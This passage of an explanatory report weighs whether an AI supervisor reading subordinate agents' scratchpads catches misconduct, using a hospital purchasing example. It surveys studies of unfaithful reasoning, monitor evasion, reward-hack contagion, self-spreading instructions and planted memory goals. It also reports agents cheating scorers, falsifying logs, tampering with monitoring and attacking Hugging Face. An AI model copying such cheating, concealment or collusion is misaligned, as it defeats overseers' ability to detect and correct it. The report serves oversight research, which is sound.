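Guan and colleagues argue that, for most practical purposes, a scratchpad does not have to be faithful, that is, to reflect what determined the model's behaviour. It only needs to contain enough for a reader to recognise the misconduct. That is reasonable if the hospital wants to stop a bad order, but the real reason matters if it wants to know whether the subordinate left out Supplier D on purpose.

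Nobody can establish faithfulness from a single scratchpad, so researchers compare pairs of runs. Mirtaheri and Belkin give a model a multiple-choice question, then give it the same question with a hint, such as a remark that an expert prefers option A. If the model switches to the hinted option, they call its reasoning "motivated". If it gives the same answer both times and that answer is not the hinted option, they call the reasoning "resistant". If it picks the hinted option both with and without the hint, they call the reasoning "aligned".

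In the motivated and aligned cases, the model gives the same final answer, and its scratchpad may contain an equally sensible argument for it. The two cases differ only in the run without the hint. A motivated model's scratchpad is unfaithful when it never mentions the hint and presents the answer as the result of the model's own analysis. Earlier studies that Mirtaheri and Belkin cite found that DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet often failed to mention misleading hints.

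The hospital could do the same with a salesperson's e-mail by running the price comparison once with the e-mail and once without it. If the subordinate picks Supplier B only when the e-mail is present, and its scratchpad contains only reasoning about price and delivery times, it has left out a cause of its decision. That explanation misleads the supervisor even though the subordinate may not have lied, since the experiment does not show that it knew about the influence and chose to conceal it.

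### Influences that nobody told the model to hide

Most tests of scratchpad reading give the model an instruction or a reason to hide something. Duzan and Cooper Stickland suspected that this made reading look more effective than it would be in ordinary use. In August 2026, they published an experiment that presented each irrelevant detail to the model in two ways. In the explicit version, the user told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had done so. In the implicit version, the same detail appeared as a passing remark.

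The study tested seven reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, on four kinds of task. In the first, the model made everyday choices, such as which flight to book, after a remark that people had criticised one airline's labour practices. In the second, it rated essays, job applicants, patients' urgency or creative writing, and the material included details such as a patient saying that Mercury was in retrograde. In the third, it answered very hard multiple-choice questions after seeing worked examples whose correct answers were all in a position that gave them away. In the fourth, it wrote code and chose which software library to use.

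The reader, based on GPT-5, was given the exact detail to look for. The table shows how often it detected the detail's influence when the detail had changed the model's behaviour. The last column shows results with an added system prompt of the kind a developer might write to keep a model on topic.

| Task | Told to act on the detail and conceal it | Passing remark or pattern | The same, with a prompt to stay on topic |
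|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Ratings | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Hard multiple choice | 60% | 5% for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini | Not tested |
| Choosing a software library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

Models that were ordered to hide something usually gave themselves away by discussing the orders in their scratchpads. A passing remark came with no orders to discuss, but it still changed 31% to 53% of everyday choices, depending on the model. Models don't always stay silent about such influences, since in the coding experiment they nearly always mentioned what had made them change libraries.

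The last column should worry anyone who writes standing rules for subordinates. One of the prompts told the model to base its analysis on practical factors such as price, timing and convenience, not background details, and a purchasing department might well write the same rule. In the everyday choices, the prompt barely reduced how often the remark changed the decision, but it cut detection from 16% to 5%. So the rule would make the subordinate's reasoning look more professional without making its choice much less biased. In the rating task, part of the fall in detection came from scratchpads in which the model mentioned the detail and said it was setting that detail aside.

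Duzan and Cooper Stickland also tested the argument from necessary reasoning. They replaced a simple remark about a company's misconduct with a chain of facts scattered through the prompt, which a model had to connect before it could act on them. For example, an airline operated under another company's licence, that company used a contractor, and the contractor had withheld overtime pay. In the everyday choices, this change raised detection from 12% to 51% for the remarks that could be rewritten this way. For Opus 4.5, detection rose from 6% to 76%.

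That supports the argument, but the reader still missed about half the cases. Stronger models also needed longer chains before they had to reason in writing. Six links were enough for most of the models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed fifteen.

For the Claude models, the reader saw only Anthropic's summaries of their reasoning, which may have left out some mentions of a remark. This can't explain the whole gap, since detection was also low for most of the models whose full reasoning the reader saw. The reader's verdicts matched human judges' verdicts in 88% of a sample of 120 cases. A more important limit is that none of these models was pursuing a goal of its own. The experiment studied unreported bias, so it doesn't show how a model with its own reasons to deceive would write.

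### Looking inside the model

An influence that the scratchpad doesn't mention may still be detectable in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from those numbers. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probe fits a predictor, finds which patterns in the numbers most affect its predictions, gives those patterns more weight and fits again, ten times over. They trained it on the hinted questions described above, for which the paired runs had already shown whether the model's reasoning was motivated.

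The experiments used three small open-weight models, Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, and excluded cases in which the scratchpad openly mentioned the hint. A probe of the activations at the end of the reasoning distinguished motivated answers from aligned ones better than GPT-5 nano, which read the whole scratchpad. The advantage was large for Qwen and Gemma and smaller for Llama. A probe applied before the model wrote anything did about as well as GPT-5 nano did with the full text.

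That early signal suggests that a model sometimes chooses an answer first and then writes an argument for it. In one set of questions, Qwen's scratchpads never mentioned the hint, but a probe at the start of the reasoning could tell with 99% accuracy which option the hint had favoured. The probe's accuracy fell to near chance in the middle and rose to 95% towards the end, as though the model had returned to the hint to answer.

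The comparison put the scratchpad reader at a disadvantage, because GPT-5 nano is a small model and the experiment excluded the cases that would have been easiest for it. The early probe was also far from perfect. It scored between 65% and 82% at picking out motivated cases from all the others, on a scale where guessing gives 50%. It was trained on multiple-choice questions with known hints, so it might not detect a purchasing agent's reasons for favouring a supplier.

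A hospital that runs its own open-weight model could still add probes to its reader, because it has access to the activations. Customers of closed models lack that access and would have to rely on whatever checks the developer runs. The probe also gives only a score, which might indicate that something other than the stated argument had influenced the price comparison, but not what it was. The supervisor would still have to investigate.

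### What newer models can do without writing

The experiments described so far used models from 2025 or earlier. In May 2026, Jordan Taylor, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, still thought that overseers could usually catch AI systems that deliberately misbehaved, for instance by reading their scratchpads. Taylor also warned that researchers might be "playing on easy-mode". In the same month, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) described how monitoring based on necessary reasoning could become less effective.

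The institute tested for this in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published on 2 December 2026. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. This affects common practice, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical to use one frontier agent to review another's actions and reasoning.

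The researchers asked models to solve mathematics problems without writing down any working, and estimated how long each problem would take a student who is good at competition mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models tested before it. These figures come from 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

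The minutes measure how difficult the problems are, not how long the model thinks. Planning a fraud also differs from solving a competition problem, since it may involve tools, other agents and events over several days. Still, the argument from necessary reasoning depends on models not being able to do the hard part silently, and by this measure the amount they can do silently has grown nearly sevenfold. GPT-6 Astra may be able to silently plan a scheme that an earlier model would have had to work out in writing.

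Models have also become better at keeping particular content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to. According to 凤凰网, they still struggle to sustain this over tens of thousands of words of reasoning, and the institute gave no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use. In simulated tests where monitors saw only the models' actions, recent models evaded detection more often than earlier ones.

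Some models take their readers into account. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching. Shorter scratchpads are generally harder to monitor, so this is bad for oversight even if the agents have nothing to hide.

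Google DeepMind acknowledged that its own Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traced part of the trend to how developers build models. Better basic training and some architecture changes let models do more reasoning without writing it down, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give them more control over what they write. OpenAI expects models' scratchpads to become harder to monitor as the models grow more capable. A year earlier, Guan and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability. The two results are compatible, because a model that has enough control over its scratchpad to hide its reasoning may not do so.

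More recent evidence also supports reading agents' reasoning. OpenAI's agents had tried to alter their own logs and weaken the monitoring of internal work, but 凤凰网 reports that their reasoning in these cases was still transparent. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with their reasoning. The UK institute also considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to disguise or takes long reasoning to carry out, though it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

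### Which deceptions a reader can expect to find

In the hospital, a reader is most likely to catch a subordinate that is following someone else's secret instructions. If an e-mail told the price subordinate to favour Supplier B and keep quiet about it, the subordinate would probably discuss that instruction in its scratchpad before obeying it. A reader should also be good at catching fraud that requires lengthy calculations or a consistent set of false figures, although the newest models can do more of this work without writing it out.

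The omission of Supplier D is harder to judge. Baker and colleagues' coding agent wrote down shortcuts just as simple, so a subordinate might well note that the registration is tedious and that nobody will miss one supplier. But it doesn't need to write this, and it may leave it out if it expects a reader. The actions are better evidence here, because they show the omission whatever the subordinate wrote about its reasons. The reader should check the scratchpad against these actions, because monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue, as Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*.

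A supervisor reading the scratchpad will usually miss a preference that the subordinate picked up from a passing remark, and it can't find an intention to deceive if the subordinate has none. If a salesperson's false claim about Supplier D has ended up in the subordinate's memory as a fact, the subordinate will repeat it sincerely. The hospital will then be deceived even though the scratchpad accurately records what the subordinate believes.

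For the same reason, a clean scratchpad is much stronger evidence that nothing is wrong in some cases than in others. Suppose one price comparison in ten is dishonest or biased, and the reader never raises a false alarm. If the reader catches 95% of the bad comparisons, as GPT-4o did with the coding tricks, a comparison it passes has about a 0.6% chance of being bad. If it catches only 16%, as with the remarks in the everyday choices, the chance is about 8.5%, only slightly below the original 10%. To find that kind of bias, the hospital would do better to remove the salesperson's remark, rerun the comparison and see whether Supplier B still wins.

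## How reading can mislead the supervisor or spread bad behaviour

Reading the price subordinate's scratchpad can make the supervisor's judgement worse. The subordinate may have written a convincing excuse for leaving out Supplier D, and the supervisor may accept it. After reading 200,000 tokens of the subordinate's work, the supervisor may also adopt the subordinate's view of the job and report the omission as a sensible way to save time. The text may change the supervisor's behaviour too, since it might copy the shortcut in its own work or obey an instruction that a supplier had planted in a catalogue page.

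An excuse misleads the supervisor about one record, but a copied shortcut or a planted instruction can spread to all the other subordinates because the supervisor writes their instructions. Researchers call this contagion.

### Excuses that persuade a reader

Howe and Carroll (2025) tested persuasion directly in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They trained a small open-weight model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, to favour one kind of answer, then gave it written principles that required the opposite. In one of five tasks, training rewarded the model for recommending a small immediate payoff, while the principles required it to recommend a larger, later one. In another, training rewarded it for answering harmful requests.

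As the training went on, the model broke the principles more often and increasingly twisted them in its scratchpads to fit its answers. In one scratchpad, it argued that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry, which would raise awareness and lead to social change. Howe and Carroll call this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning towards a conclusion the model already favours. (Mirtaheri and Belkin used the term more narrowly, for answers that a hint had changed.) Such a scratchpad can mislead its reader even if it faithfully records how the model reasoned.

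The reader was a copy of the same Llama model without the extra training. It judged each answer twice, once from the principles and the answer alone, and once with the scratchpad as well. Howe and Carroll counted the cases in which the reader correctly spotted a violation without the scratchpad, then approved the same answer after reading it. The number of these cases rose during training in all five tasks.

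The count leaves out any cases in which the scratchpad helped the reader, so it can't show whether reading did more harm than good. A stronger reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was misled by the reasoning in at most two of about 60 cases, however long the training had lasted. Howe and Carroll reply that companies usually choose small, fast models as monitors to save time and money. Passing doubtful cases to a larger model would not solve this, because a small reader that has accepted an excuse won't flag the case as doubtful. But Flash-Lite was one of Google's cheaper models, so the gap in ability between agent and reader may matter more than price. The reader that the excuses misled was the same size as the agent, and it is not yet clear whether the most capable models could recognise such excuses in one another's reasoning.

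Anthropic found a similar problem in a commercial product. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether the company's coding agent may run a command without asking the user. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the tool results or anything the agent wrote about its commands. Anthropic removes the agent's words so that it can't "talk the classifier into making a bad call". When the engineers put both back, the classifier did worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. But the engineers restored both together, so the test doesn't show how much of the decline came from the agent's framing and how much from the extra length.

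Baker and colleagues' reader did much better with the scratchpad than without it, which seems to contradict this result, but the agents being read were different. Theirs openly planned to cheat, whereas the agents in Anthropic's test set were mostly trying to help, and their reasoning looked like ordinary problem-solving that had gone too far. If the price subordinate writes that nobody will miss one supplier, the scratchpad exposes the misbehaviour. If it writes that the wards need gloves by Friday and Supplier D's registration would take too long, the supervisor may well agree, even though the subordinate never checked how long the registration takes.

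### Taking on the agents' point of view

A reader can also gradually adopt an agent's view of events without being persuaded by any single argument. The best-documented case is in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They examined how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

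In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given one often looked for a way to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, much of this about how to fool the automatic scorer. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

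The investigation is one of the closest real cases to a supervisor with full read access. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts with complete scratchpads. Most transcripts were very long, and many ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed subordinates of their own and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

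The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a description that made the change look harmless. The reader's account never made clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second reader to check, it replied that the first account might have overstated the problem. It treated the approval of fellow attackers on the message board as a form of permission, and said the attacker might have believed that the repository's owner had approved the change too.

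METR did not measure how often this happened, or compare these readers with others that saw only the agents' actions. The readers also made more ordinary careless mistakes, and one overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Some of their sympathy for the agents may therefore have been poor judgement that had little to do with the scratchpads. The investigators improved the results somewhat by changing the readers' prompts, but believed a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

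METR also worried that reading the transcripts might encourage the AI readers to collude, because thousands of messages about helping one's peers might make a reader more inclined to protect them. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident, making up about 5% of the agents. METR noticed no case in which a reader lied, but was not confident that it would have detected one.

The agents had falsified entries in over 7% of the transcripts. All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests that were easy to spot and were meant to fool the scorer, not people, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. A false record would mislead even a reader that no excuse could sway, and better prompts for the reader can't fix that.

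Over 90% of the 533 agents that were already using the message board when the attack began soon joined the attack, which suggests contagion. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have reached mostly agents that needed little persuading.

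### Copying a cheat

An experiment can separate the effect of what agents read from the effect of their existing inclinations. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The rules forbade code written just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail, or stop and report the faulty test.

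Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a shared file of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. The software had marked each submission as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it failed. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% then cheated.

They may have done so because the file permitted it, or just because it contained working code. Vaid tried to separate these explanations by varying the file's text about the cheat. The rows below come from three experiments with slightly different set-ups, so small differences between rows mean little.

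| What the agent saw in the shared file | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A live teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat that Vaid had planted | 96% |
| The planted cheat, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Both explanations seem partly right. Whether the cheat was marked as accepted or rejected made a large difference. One sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the tests also led 30 of 68 agents to cheat without seeing an example. But many agents copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected, which showed them a method without giving them permission to use it.

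Models differed widely. One accepted cheat raised the share of GPT-5.6 Terra agents that cheated from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled work, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The cheating stopped when these networks moved on to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

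All these agents were peers, each trying to pass the same kind of test as the teammate whose code it read, so each had a use for the cheat. A supervisor looking for misconduct has no test to pass. The closest match to such a supervisor in Vaid's experiments is the AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. It ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, which readily copied cheats as a worker. A model's role may therefore affect how it responds to cheats more than whether it has seen one.

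Although the reviewer showed good judgement, 59 of the 172 workers who saw the cheats afterwards still cheated. In the hospital, the greater danger may be what the supervisor passes on. If it saves the price subordinate's work in a shared folder as an example of a finished comparison, the next subordinate could learn from it that two price lists are enough. Even a note saying that the hospital rejected the comparison for leaving out a supplier would show how to finish the job faster.

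### Supervisors that favour the cheating agent

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested supervisors as well as peers in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained small open-weight models until the models cheated on coding tests, then had them work with agents without this training.

Among peers, the results varied between companies' models as much as Vaid's did, but in the opposite order. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 52% of its own submissions after reading three programs that a cheating agent had written for other tasks, and in 85% after reading ten. GPT-5.5 cheated in less than 1% of its first attempts, but after reading ten programs it cheated in about 25% of cases where its first attempt had failed and it could try again. A model's resistance in one test is evidently a poor predictor of its behaviour in another.

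In the supervisor test, a model chose one of four agents for each task, and one of the four had been trained to cheat. The supervisor could see the agents' earlier programs, how often these had passed, and how large and expensive each agent's model was. Several supervisors chose the cheating agent more often than they chose the same agent without that training, because the cheating agent's programs passed more often. The supervisors had not started cheating themselves.

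The programs these supervisors were given to read contained evidence of cheating. Unless it is told to look for misconduct, a supervisor may use the record only to find out which subordinates get results. The hospital's supervisor, for example, may send more price comparisons to a subordinate that always finishes early.

Hu and colleagues also worked out when cheating grows as agents read one another's work. Let *x* be the share of cheats among the passing programs that agents pass on, and suppose that each new agent reads *k* of them. While cheats are rare, the chance that the agent reads one is about *kx*. Let θ₁ be the chance that it then cheats successfully, and *u*₀ the chance that an agent passes the tests when it has seen no cheats. The share of cheats in the next round is then approximately

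*x*ₙₑₓₜ ≈ (*k*θ₁ / *u*₀) · *x*

Cheating spreads if the fraction in brackets is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. For example, suppose each agent reads five programs and, if one of them is a cheat, has a 10% chance of copying it. If agents pass honestly 80% of the time, the fraction is 0.63 and cheating dies out. If they pass honestly 25% of the time, the fraction is 2 and cheating doubles each round until it is no longer rare.

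So contagion is most likely on hard tasks, where little honest work succeeds and gets passed on. In one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents on hard tasks, cheating increased after the agent that first cheated had left. The code comments justifying the cheating also became more common and more persuasive along the chain. A hospital that gives new subordinates many old records to learn from raises *k*, and should check those records before sharing them.

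### Instructions and biases that travel through text

A cheat can spread without any agent trying to spread it, but other text spreads because it contains a request to pass it on. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied such text in *Mind Viruses*, using teams of six agents working on a software project. They instructed one agent to promote an idea, such as the welfare of whales or the supremacy of AI over humans. They counted another agent as infected if, at the end, its memory file clearly promoted the idea.

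Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 agents adopted the idea of AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 agents did not. Harmless ideas spread more easily. When a harmful idea spread among Gemini 3 Flash agents, they often discussed converting or isolating colleagues who had not joined them, but they rarely took any truly harmful action.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested chains in which agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost their context, so that an idea could survive only in their files. An infected agent's success in spreading the idea depended heavily on where it had saved the text. It infected the next agent in 55% of meetings when the text was in a file that the software automatically loads into the agent's instructions, but in 17% when the text was in any other file, mostly because the infected agent overlooked or ignored it. A supplier's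 claim in the hospital's shared folder is therefore less dangerous than the same claim in the standing instructions that every subordinate receives.

Memory can also carry a goal from one agent to another whose own task is unrelated. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tests this with 11 models and 20 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent with harmful instructions wants to delete a folder but can't, so it writes the goal into its memory. A later agent inherits that memory. It has normal instructions and an unrelated task, but it is able to delete the folder. According to the paper's full title, auditing or disabling memory is not enough.

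A message can even influence a reader's answers about a subject it never mentions. Language models associate some numbers with unrelated words. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a fondness for the number 613 goes with a preference for lions. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) told the first agent in a chain of six to love such a number and spread that love, then asked every agent about its favourite animal. They discarded the few conversations that named the animal associated with the number. Agents further along the chain still chose that animal more often than usual, though the effect weakened with each step. Numbers picked at random also shifted the answers, so part of the change came from having a conversation at all. In a second test, numbers that made the first agent less truthful also reduced other agents' accuracy.

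The finding about lions may not carry over to glove orders. The models were small, every agent in a chain ran on the same model, and no supervisor took part. The associations also differ from model to model, so a reader built on another model would probably not pick up the same preference. But a reader looking for suspicious content would find none in these messages, and ordinary paraphrasing didn't remove the effect.

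### Taking over a job that has already gone wrong

A supervisor that has to finish a subordinate's task reads the record as the history of its own task, which might make it more likely to carry on in the same way. UK AISI tested this by placing four Claude models partway through research tasks in which earlier actions had begun to sabotage AI safety work. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 Preview in none. None of the four sabotaged anything when they started the task themselves.

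UK AISI calls this evidence less direct than tests of what models do unprompted, because models may never face such situations in real use. It still considers the test useful because one model could inherit another's work. Another problem is that a model may recognise that it did not write the history it was given. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar test with 500 transcripts, in which a well-behaved model should stop and report what has gone wrong. A model with bad intentions could pass by confessing only to misconduct it recognised as planted.

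The low rates are fairly reassuring for the hospital's supervisor, because it would normally read a subordinate's record as someone else's work. The risk is higher if the supervisor instead resumes the price subordinate's session.

### When agents resist or report

Spreading bad behaviour on purpose has often been difficult. Papadopoulos and colleagues needed an automated search over many versions to find texts that spread well. Even then, the ideas tended to become vaguer and milder as agents retold them, and agents with real work to do often forgot to pass them on. The same search failed in a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message. On Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, the researchers found several similar attempts but no sign that any had been very successful.

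Good behaviour can spread through the same channels. Agents that had been warned about self-spreading text sometimes persuaded an infected agent to delete the text from its files. In September 2026, Paglieri and colleagues published a case study of cheating and whistleblowing in swarms of research agents. According to Vaid, some of these agents reported a cheat to the others but lacked the tools to stop it from spreading. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, the Cooperative AI Foundation knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others.

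Vaid's experiments help explain why reporting may fail. When a team included one cheat and nobody objected, 61 of 80 agents copied it. That fell to 12 after one honest agent had posted a warning, and to 2 after two warnings. But warnings were much less effective when they came after the system had accepted the cheat. In another experiment, 82% of agents cheated after such a warning, compared with 20% when the same warning was about an unlabelled cheat.

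One argument for letting the supervisor read its subordinates' messages is that an honest subordinate can warn its peers but usually can't reverse a decision, whereas the supervisor can withhold approval until it has looked into the complaint. If the hospital subordinate that handles ordering notices that Supplier D is missing and says so only in its scratchpad, a supervisor that reads only final answers will never learn of it.

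### Protecting the reader

A reader without any tools is the safest kind because it can't act on instructions in what it reads, such as a line on a catalogue page saying to order 10,000 boxes from Supplier B. The supervisor can't work this way because it has to hand out tasks and use the results, so this protection requires a separate reader. Claude Code's auto mode comes close to this arrangement. When a subordinate finishes, a classifier checks its full history of actions before the results return to the supervisor. If the classifier finds something suspicious, it attaches a warning but doesn't discard the results, so the supervisor still receives the suspicious material and may ignore the warning.

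Anthropic also checks each task when the supervisor assigns it. The supervisor's instructions look like the user's to a subordinate, so a task that nobody asked for appears fully authorised. This check would matter most after the supervisor had read something that changed its behaviour.

Giving the reader a fresh context for each record limits how much one record can affect its judgement of the next. Vaid found that 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The agents in this study were workers, not readers, but the same precaution is easy to apply to readers. However, a reader that sees one record at a time can't notice that the e-mail subordinate and the price subordinate give suspiciously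 similar accounts. METR's investigation depended on tracing messages from the agents that wrote them to the agents that read them.

A verdict in a fixed format limits what the reader can pass on. Auto mode's classifier first answers with a single token, yes or no, which leaves no room for an excuse or a planted instruction. An excuse can still sway the answer, and nobody can check a yes that comes without an explanation. This first stage also raises many false alarms, so a second stage reasons at length about whatever the first flags. The hospital could, for example, ask its reader to add the rule that the subordinate broke and the number of the log entry where it happened. The supervisor or a staff member could then look up the entry without reading the reader's opinion of it.

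The reader's prompt can also describe the record as data to examine, not instructions to follow. How well this works seems to depend on the wording. A short warning about ideas that try to spread themselves gave Papadopoulos and colleagues' agents near-total protection, even against texts the researchers had developed to overcome it. In Vaid's experiments, a note that the shared file was for information only reduced cheating by GPT-4.1 agents from 86% to just 80%, while a note acknowledging that the test was faulty reduced it to 44%. Vaid's agents were not obeying instructions in the file, so telling them it contained none helped little. A prompt for the hospital's reader should probably name what it may find, including plausible excuses, claims that someone has already approved an action, and requests to pass text on. This adds only a few sentences, but a reader that expects manipulation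 may also start to distrust honest explanations.

Anthropic withholds the agent's reasoning from the classifier, which removes the agent's excuses but also any confession. Withholding the tool results as well protects the classifier from planted instructions but leaves it unable to tell whether the agent found a piece of information or made it up. In the hospital, such a classifier could still notice the unopened price lists, but it would not see the note about Supplier D's lower price. Even without the agent's excuses, a reader can come up with its own. Auto mode's classifier missed 17% of the overreaching actions, and in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

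Hu and colleagues found that hiding whether the work succeeded can also help. Separate models that checked programs before release blocked most cheats, but most of these models let more through once they could see that a program had passed its tests. The strictest also rejected some genuine solutions.

The hospital could use two copies of the reader. One would judge the price comparison from the actions alone and log its verdict. The other would then judge it with the scratchpad as well, and the hospital would investigate if either flagged a problem. This would have caught every case that Howe and Carroll counted, because their reader had judged each of those answers correctly before it saw the reasoning. The second copy could still catch an agent that openly plans to cheat in its scratchpad.

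The reader would do some of the work twice, and an honest subordinate would have two chances to trigger a false alarm. A good explanation would no longer be enough to clear the subordinate. Suppose it left out Supplier D because D's safety certificate had expired, and explained this only in its scratchpad. The first reader would still flag the missing supplier, and someone at the hospital would have to check the certificate.

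## Choosing who reads: the supervisor or a separate model

The hospital's supervisor model is already running and could read the subordinates' records. It has information about what the order is for, whereas a separate reader costs extra and starts with no information about the job. But a supervisor that finds misconduct has to decide whether to act on it, and stopping to investigate makes its own work look slower. The supervisor may also be a copy of the model whose record it is reading.

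### What the supervisor knows

Some faults are visible only to a reader that knows the whole job. If the patient-use subordinate counts the gloves on two wards and the hospital has three, its record can still look complete and careful. The supervisor knows about the third ward because it wrote the assignment. It may also know a good reason to leave out Supplier D, such as a contract the hospital has just ended, and so avoid raising a false alarm.

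The supervisor can also prevent harm by sending the price comparison back before the ordering subordinate buys anything. A separate reader that works through the records overnight would find the omission after the order had gone out. The hospital could avoid this delay by running the reader before the results go back to the supervisor, as Claude Code's auto mode does with its classifier.

A hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows how important it can be to know the whole job. The attackers had Claude split their work into harmless-looking tasks, which other Claude agents carried out. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anthropic's monitoring failed because the attackers spread the harmful work across many agents. The agent that divided the work was best placed to see the job's purpose, but it was working for the attackers.

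So the hospital should give a separate reader the supervisor's plan and assignments as well as the subordinates' records. That would supply most of the missing knowledge and let the reader check the supervisor too. This arrangement requires readable assignments, which OpenAI's multi-agent interface does not provide.

### Tirole's model of a silent supervisor

Economists have long studied supervisors who keep quiet about what they find. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) models a three-level organisation in which an agent works for a principal, and a supervisor observes the agent and reports to the principal. In Tirole's example, a worker makes pieces for a factory, some of them faulty. The owner can't check their quality in time, so the worker's pay can depend only on what the worker delivers and on what a production engineer reports after inspecting a sample. The engineer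 can understate the number of faulty pieces.

If the owner can see every payment in the factory, the owner can get honest reports by paying the engineer a fixed wage, because the engineer then gains nothing by lying. The owner can then pay the worker less when the engineer reports more faults. This no longer works if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, because both do better if the engineer reports few faults and they share the worker's extra pay. In this example, the engineer's reports become worthless, and the owner would be better off not hiring an engineer.

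Tirole expected most hidden rewards to take some form other than money. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier as evidence that supervisors side with the people they supervise. Crozier had found it very hard to get information from foremen in the French tobacco monopoly and a Paris accounting office.

In Tirole's 1986 version of the model, the principal can make secret deals unprofitable by paying the supervisor for reports. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) describes the trade-off in that version: the supervisor's income depends on what inspections happen to find, so the principal has to compensate a supervisor who dislikes risk. A 1992 version adds a cost to the secret deal, so only part of what the agent gives up reaches the supervisor.

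Let *G* be what concealment is worth to the agent, and *k* the share of a bribe that is left for the supervisor after the costs of the deal. The reward for a report, *r*, must then satisfy

*r* ≥ *k* · *G*

Suppose a dishonest human buyer at the hospital gains 10 if the supervisor conceals a fault, and half of any bribe is lost to the costs of the deal. A bribe is then worth at most 5 to the supervisor, so a report must earn the supervisor at least 5. If the deal cost nothing, a report would have to earn 10. The hospital could also punish faults less harshly, which would reduce the buyer's gain, *G*, and give the buyer less reason to offer a bribe. Tirole concluded that the threat of collusion can considerably limit the incentives an organisation can use.

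A supervisor can also avoid having anything to report by not monitoring its subordinates. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extended the model to agents who pay the supervisor to stop monitoring them. The principal can ignore this kind of collusion if monitoring is likely to produce information with little effort. An AI supervisor reads more easily than a person does, but the text clutters its context, so it may still have a reason to leave records unopened. The hospital could check this by logging which records the supervisor opens.

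### Shared interests without a bribe

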